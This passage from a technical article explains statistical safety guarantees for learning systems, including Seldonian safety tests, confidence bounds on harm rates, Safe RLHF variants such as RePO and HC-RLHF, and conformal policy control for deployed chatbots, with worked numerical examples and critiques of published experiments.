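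Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution within the stated range, so it has to allow for the worst one. The t bound uses the observed variation and is usually much tighter, but it assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed. By the central limit theorem, this becomes approximately true as the sample grows, but it is rarely exactly true, so the real probability of failure can exceed δ. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on a reasonable but false assumption like this one. They point out that medical researchers routinely use the t-test, but say that designers should state such assumptions openly and should not call a quasi-Seldonian algorithm Seldonian by requiring users to apply it only to perfectly normal data.

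When each output is simply harmful or harmless, a third bound is available. The exact binomial bound is the highest harm rate at which a sample with so few harmful outputs would still occur at least 5% of the time. It needs no approximation, only independent outputs. For 100 held-out outputs at 95% confidence, the upper bounds on the harm rate are:

| Harmful outputs in 100 | Exact binomial | Student's t | Hoeffding |
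|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 0% | 12.2% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.2% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 4.3% | 14.2% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 5.8% | 15.2% |

With a 5% limit, a chatbot passes under the exact bound if it produces at most one harmful output, and under the t bound if it produces at most two. No chatbot passes under Hoeffding's inequality at this sample size, because the margin alone is 12.2 percentage points. A chatbot with no harmful outputs would need 600 outputs to pass under Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 59 under the exact bound.

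The extra harmful output that the t bound allows weakens the guarantee considerably. A chatbot with a true harm rate just above 5% passes the exact test 3.7% of the time, within the permitted 5%, but it passes the t-test about 12% of the time. With 1,000 outputs, the t-test figure falls to about 6%. The t bound is also unreliable when a sample contains no harmful outputs, because the standard deviation is then zero and the bound is 0%, however small the sample. A chatbot with a true harm rate of 8% produces no harmful outputs in a sample of ten about 43% of the time, and it would then pass the t-test.

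Thomas and colleagues compared the first two bounds on the résumé example, in which the gap between two groups' average prediction errors must be at most 0.10, using 200 simulated datasets of each size. The algorithm with Hoeffding's inequality never returned a line that broke the limit, but it needed about 300,000 applicants to return a line more than half the time. The algorithm with the t bound needed about 10,000, and it returned a line that broke the limit for fewer than 5% of the datasets at every size.

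Even 10,000 applicants is a lot for this problem. With only 1,600, a line with no measured gap has a true gap within the limit about 95% of the time. But calculating that percentage requires the true distribution of applicants, which the company doesn't have. Much of the additional data is needed to show from the sample alone that the line is acceptable.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof takes three steps.

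1. Once the algorithm has chosen the candidate θ_c, the candidate is a fixed policy, and the safety data are a fresh sample that had no influence on the choice. The bound therefore works as it would for any policy chosen in advance: Pr(g(θ_c) > U) ≤ δ.
2. The algorithm returns an unsafe policy only if g(θ_c) > 0 and U ≤ 0. Whenever both are true, g(θ_c) > U.
3. The probability of returning an unsafe policy is therefore at most δ. This holds whatever the candidate data were, so it also holds on average over all candidate data.

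No Solution Found counts as acceptable because g ≤ 0 for that output by definition. The probability that algorithm a returns an acceptable output from data D is therefore at least 1 − δ, written Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ. *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, the home page of the group's software, lists later research in which computers checked proofs of such guarantees.

The proof does not depend on how the algorithm found the candidate. The candidate could come from a penalised objective with a badly chosen coefficient, from the Lagrangian method or from guesswork.

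The proof depends on keeping the safety data out of the search. If developers test many chatbots and keep any that passes, the first step of the proof fails, because they used the test results to choose the policy. For the same reason, developers who get No Solution Found cannot simply retrain and test again on the same safety data.

### How often a safe chatbot passes

The exact test seldom passes a chatbot that is well above the limit, but it also rejects many that meet it:

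| True harm rate | Passes with 100 outputs | Passes with 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.2% | almost never |
| Just above 5% | 4% | 4% |
| 4% | 9% | 41% |
| 2% | 40% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 74% | over 99.9% |

With 1,000 outputs, a chatbot passes if at most 38 are harmful. A chatbot with a harm rate of 4% would be acceptable to the company, but it fails more than nine times in ten when tested on only 100 outputs. To have a good chance of passing, the company needs either a much larger sample or a chatbot with a harm rate far below the limit, which may be less helpful. This is the main drawback of the guarantee, and it is greatest when data are scarce.

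*CSPI-MT* (2024), a paper on testing whether a new policy is better than the current one, also argues that the safety checks in earlier methods may have too little statistical power, so these methods fall back on the current policy too often. It proposes a more powerful test so that more real improvements pass.

### When the algorithm returns nothing

The algorithm can return No Solution Found even when a safe policy exists. There may be too little data, the search may have found a poor candidate, or a good candidate may have failed the test by chance. The simple algorithm doesn't indicate which of these happened, and UMass Amherst lists this as another open problem.

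The requirement may also be impossible to meet. In the résumé example, a company might want the two groups to have similar average errors and similar average predictions. If the line multiplies résumé quality by b, where b is between 0 and 1, the gap between the average errors is 2(1 − b) and the gap between the average predictions is 2b. The two gaps add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more. With a limit of 0.10 on each gap, a Seldonian algorithm should return No Solution Found with high probability. An algorithm that optimises a penalised objective would return a compromise that breaks at least one limit.

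An algorithm that always returned No Solution Found would satisfy the definition of a Seldonian algorithm. Thomas and colleagues rely on the designer's objective f to rule out such an algorithm by giving it a low score. They also say the approach suits applications with an existing policy to fall back on, such as the insulin settings a physician has already chosen. The framework may not be usable if someone has to make a new decision without an acceptable fallback.

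*Conformal Policy Control* argues that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the policy it returns but cannot regulate one that a third party has already trained. A company that buys such a model could still run the safety test on it, since the proof doesn't depend on where the candidate came from, but the test wouldn't make a failing model any safer.

### What the confidence level does not cover

UMass Amherst defines δ as the maximum probability that the algorithm returns a policy with g above zero. This probability is measured over every run, including those that return nothing. The share of returned policies that are unsafe can exceed δ, because it counts only the runs that return a policy.

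Suppose a company's training method always produces chatbots with a harm rate of 8%. If the company repeats the whole procedure 1,000 times with new data, about 998 runs return No Solution Found and about two return a chatbot. The algorithm returns an unsafe chatbot in only 0.2% of runs, well within the permitted 5%, but every chatbot it returns is unsafe.

A mixture of good and bad candidates gives a less extreme result. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 runs produce a candidate with a harm rate of 6% and the other 100 produce one with a rate of 2%. About 14 of the first group and about 40 of the second pass the exact test on 100 outputs. The algorithm returns an unsafe chatbot in 1.4% of runs, but about a quarter of the chatbots it returns are unsafe.

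In general,

Pr(unsafe, given that a policy is returned) ≤ δ/Pr(a policy is returned)

With δ = 0.05, if the algorithm returns a policy in 99% of runs, at most about 5.1% of the returned policies are unsafe. If it returns a policy in 10% of runs, up to half could be unsafe, and if it does so in 5% of runs or fewer, all could be. *Conformal Policy Control* summarises the guarantee as a probability of at least 1 − δ that the deployed policy satisfies the constraints. This is correct only if a run that deploys nothing new counts as a success.

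The share of returned policies that are unsafe depends on how often training produces safe candidates, which the test cannot establish. To estimate that rate, a company needs other evidence, such as the results of the same training method on earlier products. The company can also choose a smaller δ or collect more safety data so that unsafe candidates pass less often.

### The difference from chance-constrained programming

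Chance-constrained programming, which dates from the 1950s, also limits the probability of a bad outcome. Its classical methods assume a known distribution, so the user can work out which policies are safe before collecting any data. A company that knew how likely every prompt and reply was could calculate each chatbot's harm rate without a safety test.

Some variants of chance-constrained programming require only that the distribution belong to a known set or that the user be able to draw samples from it. Thomas and colleagues note that these variants usually require convex objectives and constraints or particular distributions, such as the normal distribution. They knew of no variant that could handle even the résumé example, where the user has only a sample of past applicants and wants a limit on the gap to hold with high probability.

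### Predicting students' grades

Thomas and colleagues also tried their regression algorithms on the records of the 43,303 Brazilian students, with the same limit of 0.05 grade points on the gap between men and women, at 95% confidence. The grades were averages over the first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4.

Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The gap was 0.28 for linear regression and 0.27 for both a small neural network and a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm with the t bound had a gap of 0.03. When it also penalised the gap, the result was still 0.03 with a coefficient of 0.1, and 0.01 with a coefficient of 1. Without the limit, a penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 had left a gap of 0.26, so the limit kept the gap small even when the coefficient was far too low.

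The quasi-Seldonian algorithms had a slightly higher mean squared error than the standard methods. Their predictions were fairer on average but not more accurate for every student.

The algorithms returned a solution in all 43,303 runs, but these runs amount to little more than a single trial. In each run, the researchers left out one student, trained on all the others and predicted the missing student's grade, so any two training sets shared all but one of their students. The results show that the method can find an acceptable line when it has plenty of data, but not how often it would fail on independent datasets.

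### Five definitions of fairness

The 2019 paper added an experiment with repeated trials. The algorithms had to predict whether a student's average grade would be at least 3.0, under one of five limits on unfairness:

| Definition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Disparate impact | The lower of the two groups' rates of positive predictions must be at least 80% of the higher |
| Demographic parity | The rates of positive predictions may differ by at most 0.15 |
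| Equal opportunity | The false negative rates may differ by at most 0.2 |
| Predictive equality | The false positive rates may differ by at most 0.2 |
| Equalised odds | The differences in the two error rates may add up to at most 0.35 |

A positive prediction means high grades, and a false positive is a positive prediction for a student who got low grades. The researchers chose the limits for illustration, and some are loose. Under predictive equality, for example, a classifier could pass while wrongly predicting high grades for 30% of the men with low grades and 50% of the women with low grades.

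For each amount of training data, the researchers ran 250 trials. In each trial, they drew a training set at random and checked the resulting classifier on a larger set of the remaining students. They tested a Seldonian algorithm with Hoeffding's inequality, a quasi-Seldonian one with the t bound, five standard classifiers, and two fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints.

Both new algorithms broke the limits in fewer than 5% of trials, for every definition and every amount of data. The standard classifiers typically broke them regardless of the amount of data. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints met the limits in some settings but often failed in others.

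The comparison across all five definitions disadvantages the two fairness methods, which were not designed to enforce all of them. Fairness Constraints targets disparate impact through a simpler quantity, the covariance between gender and the predictions. The version of Fairlearn tested could directly enforce only demographic parity and equalised odds, so the researchers used its equalised odds setting as a substitute for the other three definitions. Its failures on those three mainly show that users could not specify the limit they wanted. Both methods also failed on their own definitions when the training sets were small, and those failures are better evidence for the value of a safety test.

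The guarantee reduced accuracy in some cases, and with small training sets the new algorithms often returned no classifier. Runs that return no classifier cannot break a limit, so they account for part of the low failure rate. According to the documentation of the Seldonian Toolkit, software that the same group released later, such experiments measure accuracy only in runs that return a solution. The accuracy figures therefore need to be read alongside the share of runs that returned one. With enough data, the new algorithms consistently returned classifiers that were about as accurate as the best alternatives, which were often unfair.

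In the Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial E*, the group repeated the experiment with newer software and 50 trials for each amount of data, and changed the limit for demographic parity to 0.2. The newer version of Fairlearn came close to the best possible accuracy with almost any amount of data, which the 2019 version had never done. But it still violated some of the limits, including the one on disparate impact, which it violated with high probability at most sample sizes. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm needed the most data to return a classifier and to reach its best accuracy, but it was the only method that met the limits at every sample size. Even zero failures in 50 trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 5.8%, so the original 250 trials are stronger evidence that the rate stays below 5%.

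## Confidence levels in language model training

The safety test doesn't depend on how the developer found the candidate, so it can be applied to a chatbot as well as to a line that predicts exam results. In 2025, researchers added the test to Safe RLHF, a method for training language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). On its own, Safe RLHF limits a chatbot's average harm but gives no confidence level for that limit.

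### A limit on average cost

In ordinary RLHF, people give one overall preference between two responses. If one response answers a dangerous question in detail and the other politely refuses, they have to weigh helpfulness against harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two judgements. Workers labelled each response as safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 kinds of harm, then ranked responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other about 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

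The researchers used these judgements to train a reward model, which scores how helpful a response is, and a cost model, which scores how harmful it is. The cost model learns from both the rankings and the labels, so safe responses should score below zero and harmful ones above.

Dai and colleagues wanted the most helpful chatbot whose every response costs zero or less. They considered this too difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

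maximise average reward subject to average cost ≤ −d

The developer chooses d, and a Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit.

They trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, in three rounds. According to human labels, the share of harmful responses to their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The constraint doesn't account for the whole drop, because from the second round the researchers also added prompts that had provoked harmful responses. In a separate comparison, they tried seven fixed penalty coefficients from 0.01 to 100. The smallest and largest coefficients improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and coefficients of 1 and 2 still improved the model less than the multiplier did.

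### What an average permits

Suppose that 95% of a chatbot's responses cost −1 and the other 5% cost +10. The average is

0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 10 = −0.45

The chatbot meets a limit of zero, although one response in twenty is harmful. It would still meet the limit if 9% were harmful.

The problem gets worse if training lowers the cost of responses that were already safe. If half of all responses have a cost of −10 instead of −1, the other half could have a cost of +10 and the average would still be zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo et al., 2024) calls this "safety compensation".

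Dai and colleagues introduced d to control the probability of a harmful response, but it does so only indirectly. An average cost of −0.45 corresponds to 5% harmful responses if the safe ones each have a cost of −1, and to 48% if they each have a cost of −10. A developer who wants at most 5% harmful responses therefore has to find a suitable d by experiment, much as with a penalty coefficient.

Safe responses offset harmful ones less when scores cannot be negative, as in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, whose cost model gives scores between 0 and 1. If the average score is at most 0.05, fewer than 10% of responses can score above 0.5. But a result in *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) implies that the share can come arbitrarily close to 10%. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* acknowledges that its constraint holds on average and not for each response. It argues that enforcing a limit on every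 response would make training brittle, because the single worst response would drive training.

### Limits on individual responses

Peng and colleagues developed RePO, which replaces each cost C with max(C, 0) so that safe responses cannot compensate for harmful ones. For example, two responses with costs of −10 and 5 have an average cost of −2.5, which meets a limit of zero. After the replacement, their costs are 0 and 5, and the average of 2.5 exceeds the limit. The new average is zero only if no response has a cost above zero.

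During training, RePO uses safe responses only to improve helpfulness. For unsafe responses, it balances helpfulness against cost, and the weight on cost grows as long as any response in the batch is unsafe. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, this weight never falls, although the researchers cap it.

They compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two starting models:

| Model | Training | Average cost | Responses costing zero or less | Responses GPT-4 judged safe |
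|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Basic fine-tuning | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost was far below zero, yet 23% of its responses had a cost above zero. On Alpaca-7B, the two methods reached similar average costs, but RePO produced less than half as many unsafe responses. RePO also slightly raised the average helpfulness score on both models, while Safe RLHF lowered it. GPT-4 judged responses to a mostly different and apparently harder set of prompts, so its percentages are not comparable with those from the cost model, but it ranked the two methods in the same order.

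Another of their experiments tests the explanation more directly. They started from a model whose average cost already met the limit, even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make the model safer, whereas training with RePO steadily reduced the number of unsafe responses.

RePO formally aims for no response ever to be unsafe, which Peng and colleagues concede may be impossible. With a capped weight, the method in practice penalises harmful responses strongly, and 4% to 9% of responses in their tests still had a cost above zero.

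### Limits on the worst responses

A chance constraint is less strict because it allows a stated share of failures. Entesari and Fazlyab applied one to fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a new task and may undo some of its safety training. They compared the model's training loss before and after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples of safe responses. A higher loss means the model is less likely to produce the response. The constraint allowed the loss to rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of the examples.

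Gradient-based training cannot use a simple count of violations, because a small change to the model usually leaves the count unchanged. The researchers replaced the count with an upper bound that changes gradually. With the settings they used, an example that gets worse contributes ten times the increase in its loss, and an example that improves contributes nothing. The constraint then amounts to

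average of max(increase in loss, 0) ≤ 0.005

RePO uses the same technique. Since improvements do not count, the limit allows at most 5% of the examples to worsen by more than 0.1.

In the main test, half of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning on a task of classifying film reviews, 55% of Qwen-3.5-4B's responses to harmful prompts were harmful, up from 35% before. With the constraint, 34% were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B started at 79%, and ended at 91% after ordinary fine-tuning and 78% with the constraint. The 5% limit restricts how many examples get worse, so a model that was harmful before fine-tuning can meet the limit and remain harmful.

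*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents RAD, a method that compares the whole range of a model's costs with that of a reference model. RAD sorts the costs of each model's responses from lowest to highest, compares the two lists rank by rank, and requires the average improvement to reach a set amount. Developers can give more weight to the worst responses. On Qwen2.5-3B, a version that counted only the worst part of the list produced 97% safe responses, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, but it had a higher average cost and was less helpful. A version that focused on a single percentile produced only 88%, and its results varied widely between runs.

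RAD's constraint adds up the new model's improvements over the reference model at each rank, but ignores the ranks where the new model is worse. Suppose that every response from the reference model has a cost of 0, while the new model's responses have a cost of −11 in 95% of cases and +10 in the rest. If all ranks are weighted equally, the improvement is 0.95 × 11 = 10.45. This meets the researchers' requirement of 10, even though the worst responses have become much more harmful. Their proof that the chosen measure of risk falls by the required amount assumes that no rank gets worse. They report that such deteriorations typically shrink towards zero during training.

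Other researchers change the objective instead of adding a limit. Risk-averse RLHF, described in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), maximises the average reward of the worst responses but does not specify how much harm is acceptable. Limits on average cost remain common, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the limit used in Safe RLHF as the standard form of the problem.

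### Adding a safety test

RePO, RAD and the chance constraint change which kind of harm the developer limits, but none of them gives a confidence level that the trained model meets the limit on new prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence level to Safe RLHF. Its method, HC-RLHF, keeps Safe RLHF's limit on average cost and divides the prompts into one set for training and another for a safety test.

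Training has to produce a model that is likely to pass the test, so it uses a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

Here τ is the limit, and a Lagrange multiplier enforces the constraint. The margin K depends on the permitted probability of failure δ, the batch size B and the number of test prompts n:

K = 4 × t/√B + 2 × t/√n

where t comes from Student's t distribution and is about 1.3 for δ = 0.1. The researchers chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. These factors serve the same purpose as the doubled margin in the simple Seldonian algorithm.

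With batches of 128 responses and 4,000 test prompts, K is about 0.5. If costs have a standard deviation of 10, the training target is therefore an average cost about 5 points below the limit.

The trained model then answers the test prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. HC-RLHF returns the model only if

average cost + t × standard deviation/√n ≤ τ

and otherwise returns No Solution Found. With the same standard deviation of 10 and 4,000 prompts, the margin in the test is only about 0.2 points. (The published algorithm compares the bound with zero, which is correct only when τ is zero. For any other limit, it would first have to subtract τ from each score.)

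Chittepu and colleagues use the general proof for Seldonian algorithms to show that the probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ. The proof relies on a t bound, whose normal approximation is reasonable with 4,000 prompts unless a few responses have extreme costs. It also assumes that the test scores are independent and that the mix of prompts will stay the same after deployment.

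### Comparison with Safe RLHF

The researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B, using the same reward and cost models for both methods. According to the cost model, at least 97% of the responses from HC-RLHF were safe. They also had GPT-4o-mini compare the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts:

| Model | Quality judged | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
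| Llama3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

The advantage in helpfulness is unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence on harmlessness is weaker. If the two Llama models were equally harmless, a difference as large as 46 to 29 would still occur about 6% of the time. For the Qwen models, the figure is about 10%. Surprisingly, the method with the stricter safety constraint showed a clearer gain in helpfulness than in harmlessness, and the comparison doesn't explain why.

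In another experiment, they trained Llama3.2-3B on 72,000 samples, kept 4,000 for the safety test, and used a large separate dataset to check whether the average cost met each of five limits:

| Limit on average cost | Safe RLHF | HC-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Met | Met |
| −4 | Met | Met |
| −7 | Met | Met |
| −9 | Missed | Met |
| −12 | Missed | Met |

Each result comes from a single trial, which Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge is too little to estimate a failure rate. The safety test does not change the model, so it cannot explain why HC-RLHF met the two strictest limits. The more likely reason is that HC-RLHF's pessimistic constraint sets the training target well below the limit, whereas Safe RLHF uses the limit itself as the target. A developer using Safe RLHF could get a similar margin by training with a lower limit than the one required.

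### Evidence for the guarantee

To check the guarantee, the researchers ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, with a limit of zero and δ = 0.1. Each run used 1,000 training samples drawn at random from the existing data. All 30 candidates passed the safety test and met the limit on a large separate dataset.

If 30 independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. This is just below the permitted 10%, and 28 runs would not have been enough. However, the runs were not fully independent because the researchers resampled the same data.

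A more important limitation is that the test never rejected a model, so the researchers would have obtained the same 30 models and the same failure rate of zero without it. The experiment is therefore evidence that pessimistic training reliably produces models below an easy limit, which Safe RLHF also met in its single trial on the Llama model. It provides no evidence about how often the test rejects a model that exceeds the limit.

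A more informative experiment would use models whose average cost is close to the limit. If costs have a standard deviation of 10, a model whose true average is 0.1 points above the limit should pass a test with 4,000 prompts about 3% of the time, while one that is 0.5 points below should pass about 97% of the time. Training many models on both sides of the limit would be expensive, but the researchers could test one slightly unsafe model many times on different sets of prompts. Until someone does this, the main support for the test is its proof, which is strong if its assumptions hold.

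### What the confidence level applies to

HC-RLHF gives a confidence level for the average cost, so a model can pass its test even if some of its responses are harmful. The chatbot with 95% of responses at −1 and 5% at +10 has an average cost of −0.45 and a standard deviation of 2.4. With 4,000 test prompts, its upper bound would be about −0.40, and it would pass a test with a limit of zero almost every time. It would fail the pessimistic training constraint, because −0.45 + 0.5 × 2.4 is above zero. But if the safe responses cost −2 instead of −1, it would satisfy that constraint too, with 5% of its responses still harmful.

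A company could instead limit the harm rate, counting every test response with a cost above zero as harmful. To meet a limit of 2% at 90% confidence, a chatbot could produce at most 68 harmful responses in 4,000. The chatbot in the example would produce about 200 and fail.

Even then, the result would depend on whether a cost above zero means a response is harmful. In Safe RLHF, human safety labels are used to set zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model without these labels, using only comparisons of which response is more harmful. Such comparisons determine the difference between two costs but not where zero lies. If the cost model added 5 points to every score, it would predict all the comparisons equally well, but a chatbot with an average cost of −3 would then have an average of +2 and fail the test.

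A limit of zero on this scale therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of harm, however high the confidence level. To establish what it does correspond to, the company could have people label a sample of responses and check what share of those scoring near zero they consider harmful. It could also have people label the 4,000 test responses, so that the guarantee would apply to human judgements of harm instead of the cost model's scores.

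## Limiting a trained model at deployment

A company may be unable to retrain a model it has bought, even if the model fails a safety test. The company can still reduce harm by changing how it selects the model's replies. Conformal policy control does this by limiting how far the model departs from an older policy that the company knows to be safe. It extends a simpler method, conformal risk control, which adjusts one setting until the average loss on labelled examples is low enough.

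### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, tested their method on a network that outlines polyps in images of the gut. The network gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a polyp. Raising a setting, s, adds pixels to the outline. The loss is the share of the polyp that the outline misses.

The method needs n labelled images, called calibration data. It chooses the lowest s for which

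(sum of the n losses + B)/(n + 1) ≤ limit

where B is the largest possible loss, here 1. With 1,000 images and a limit of 10%, the average loss on the calibration images can be at most 9.91%.

The expected loss on the next image is then within the limit. The next image is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 images, so a setting that kept the average loss over all of them within the limit would be enough. The next image's loss is unknown, so the method uses the worst possible value, B. This never lowers the setting, and a higher setting never increases the loss.

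Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the outlines missed 9.87% of the polyp on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normal, the share missed was above 10% in about 45% of the splits. Part of that variation arises because each split had only 781 test images. But the guarantee covers only the average over all calibration sets, so some sets can still give poor settings.

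The proof requires that the loss never rise as the setting becomes more cautious, but some losses do. Suppose a medical chatbot's answer contains a true claim with a confidence score of 0.6 and a false claim with a score of 0.8. If the company removes claims that score below 0.5, both claims remain and half are false. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the true claim, so all that remains is false. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for losses like this, the method's expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the limit.

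They also describe a repair that replaces each loss with the highest value it takes at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but can be very conservative. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair with correcting the average loss in the same way instead of each example's loss, which gives a lower estimate of the risk. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that the proof depends on stability, meaning that the chosen setting should not depend much on any one example. Losses that only fall as caution increases provide this stability automatically.

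### Capping the new policy

A company that wants to limit a chatbot can change how often it gives a particular reply, but not how harmful that reply is. *Conformal Policy Control*, which Drew Prinster and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, therefore uses a setting that controls the policy instead of the loss.

Suppose a medical chatbot can give four kinds of reply, and only the fourth is harmful. The safe policy is the company's current chatbot, and the optimised policy is the one the company has bought.

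| Reply | Safe policy | Optimised policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer to a doctor | 50% | 10% | 0.2 |
| General advice | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| Tailored advice | 8% | 32% | 4 |
| Dangerous advice | 2% | 18% | 9 |

The ratio shows how much more likely the optimised policy is to give each reply. The method places a cap, β, on this ratio:

new probability ∝ min(optimised probability, β × safe probability)

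With β = 1, for example, the four values are 10%, 40%, 8% and 2%. They add up to 60%, so the method divides each by 0.6. Different caps give these policies:

| Cap β | Refer to a doctor | General advice | Tailored advice | Dangerous advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 40% | 8% | 2% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 66.7% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| 1.67 | 15% | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 44.4% | 35.6% | 8.9% |
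| 9 | 10% | 40% | 32% | 18% |

The lowest cap reproduces the safe policy, and the highest reproduces the optimised one. A cap of 1.67 gives a harm rate of exactly 5%. It also reduces tailored advice, which is harmless, because the cap restricts every reply that the safe policy seldom gives.

Tightening the cap can increase harm, because a mixture of two policies can be more harmful than either one. For example, if general advice were the harmful reply, it would make up 40% of replies under each original policy but 67% with a cap of 1.

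### Choosing and enforcing the cap

The company does not know the harm rate of the optimised policy, and finding out by deploying it could hurt people. It does have replies from the safe policy, which it can label as harmful (1) or harmless (0). It gives each of these replies a weight, equal to its probability under the capped policy divided by its probability under the safe policy. With a cap of 1.67, a referral has a weight of 0.3 and a piece of dangerous advice has a weight of 2.5. The estimated harm is

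(sum of weight × loss + w_max × B)/(sum of weights + w_max)

The terms with w_max, the largest weight that any reply could have, allow for a next reply that is as harmful as possible.

Suppose the company has 1,000 labelled replies in the same proportions as the safe policy, so 20 are dangerous. With a cap of 1.67, the estimate is (20 × 2.5 + 2.5)/1,002.5, or 5.2%, which exceeds the 5% limit. The method would set the cap at about 1.57 instead, giving a true harm rate of 4.8%. With only 100 replies, two of them dangerous, the cap would be about 1.02 and the true harm rate 3.4%.

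The search starts at the safe policy and raises the cap until the estimate exceeds the limit, then stops. Trying every cap and keeping the most permissive one that looked safe would tend to select a cap whose harm the sample understated.

The system enforces the cap by rejection sampling. It draws a reply from the optimised policy and accepts it with probability β divided by the reply's ratio, or with certainty if the ratio is below β. If it rejects the reply, it draws another. With a cap of 1.67, it always accepts referrals and general advice, but accepts tailored advice only 42% of the time and dangerous advice 19%. It needs 1.5 draws per reply on average. For very low caps, drawing from the safe policy is more efficient.

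The system never has to recognise a harmful reply at deployment. It only compares the reply's probabilities under the two policies.

### What the guarantee promises

Prinster and colleagues prove that

expected loss ≤ limit + max(limit, B − limit) × ε

where ε measures instability. It is the average relative change in the cap when one calibration example replaces another. With a limit of 5%, a maximum loss of 1 and ε of 2%, the bound is 6.9%, so the guarantee can be looser than the limit that the user chose. Capping the ratio helps because it makes the policy change gradually. A 1% change in the cap changes the probability of any reply by at most about 1%.

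The theorem also assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute when the calibration data come from several rounds of policies. The algorithm approximates them by treating the earlier policies as a single mixture, and it estimates w_max from a sample of replies. The guarantee therefore does not strictly cover the method as the researchers ran it over several rounds.

This guarantee differs from that of a Seldonian algorithm, which bounds the probability of returning a policy that breaks the limit. In the chatbot example, about 13% of samples of 100 replies from the safe policy contain no dangerous advice. The company would then typically choose a cap of about 4.4, and the harm rate would be nearly 10%. Samples with several dangerous replies lead to stricter caps, so the harm rate averaged over all samples is about 4.3%. A guarantee on expected loss permits this, but a Seldonian guarantee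 at 95% confidence does not, because the policy exceeds the 5% limit in more than 5% of samples.

The reverse can also happen, because a Seldonian algorithm's permitted failures may be harmful enough to raise its average harm above 5%.

A company can turn a guarantee about the average harm rate into one that holds with high probability by choosing a much stricter limit. If the harm rate averages at most 0.25% over possible calibration sets, the probability that it exceeds 5% is at most 5%. But the company would need a safe policy with a harm rate of at most 0.25% and at least 399 calibration examples, even if none of them were harmful. It could instead choose a cap and run a Seldonian safety test on fresh replies from the capped chatbot.

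### Experiments

The first experiment tested a related method that Prinster and colleagues developed for losses that can rise as the setting becomes more cautious. Like the search for a cap, it starts from the safest setting, but it filters claims rather than changing a policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered medical questions, GPT-4o divided each answer into claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo checked the claims against reference answers. The method removed claims with low confidence scores to limit the share of the remaining claims that were false.

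The researchers tried 20 limits from 0.5% to 10%, with 25 random splits of the data. The average share of false claims never exceeded the limit. The method kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, and often many more. One used the conservative repair for conformal risk control. The other, Learn Then Test, gives a high-probability guarantee, so that comparison partly reflects the different kinds of guarantee.

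The second experiment applied the cap to a program that chose which records to learn from. The three datasets covered robot arms, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use. The program started with 48 records and added ten more one at a time, favouring those it was most uncertain about. The researchers marked unusual records as likely to be infeasible and limited the risk of choosing an infeasible one to 20%. The method kept the risk at that level while the program's prediction error fell.

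In some cases the error was lower with the cap than without it. This is probably partly because the researchers gave infeasible records noisier labels by design. Avoiding those records directly improved the training data.

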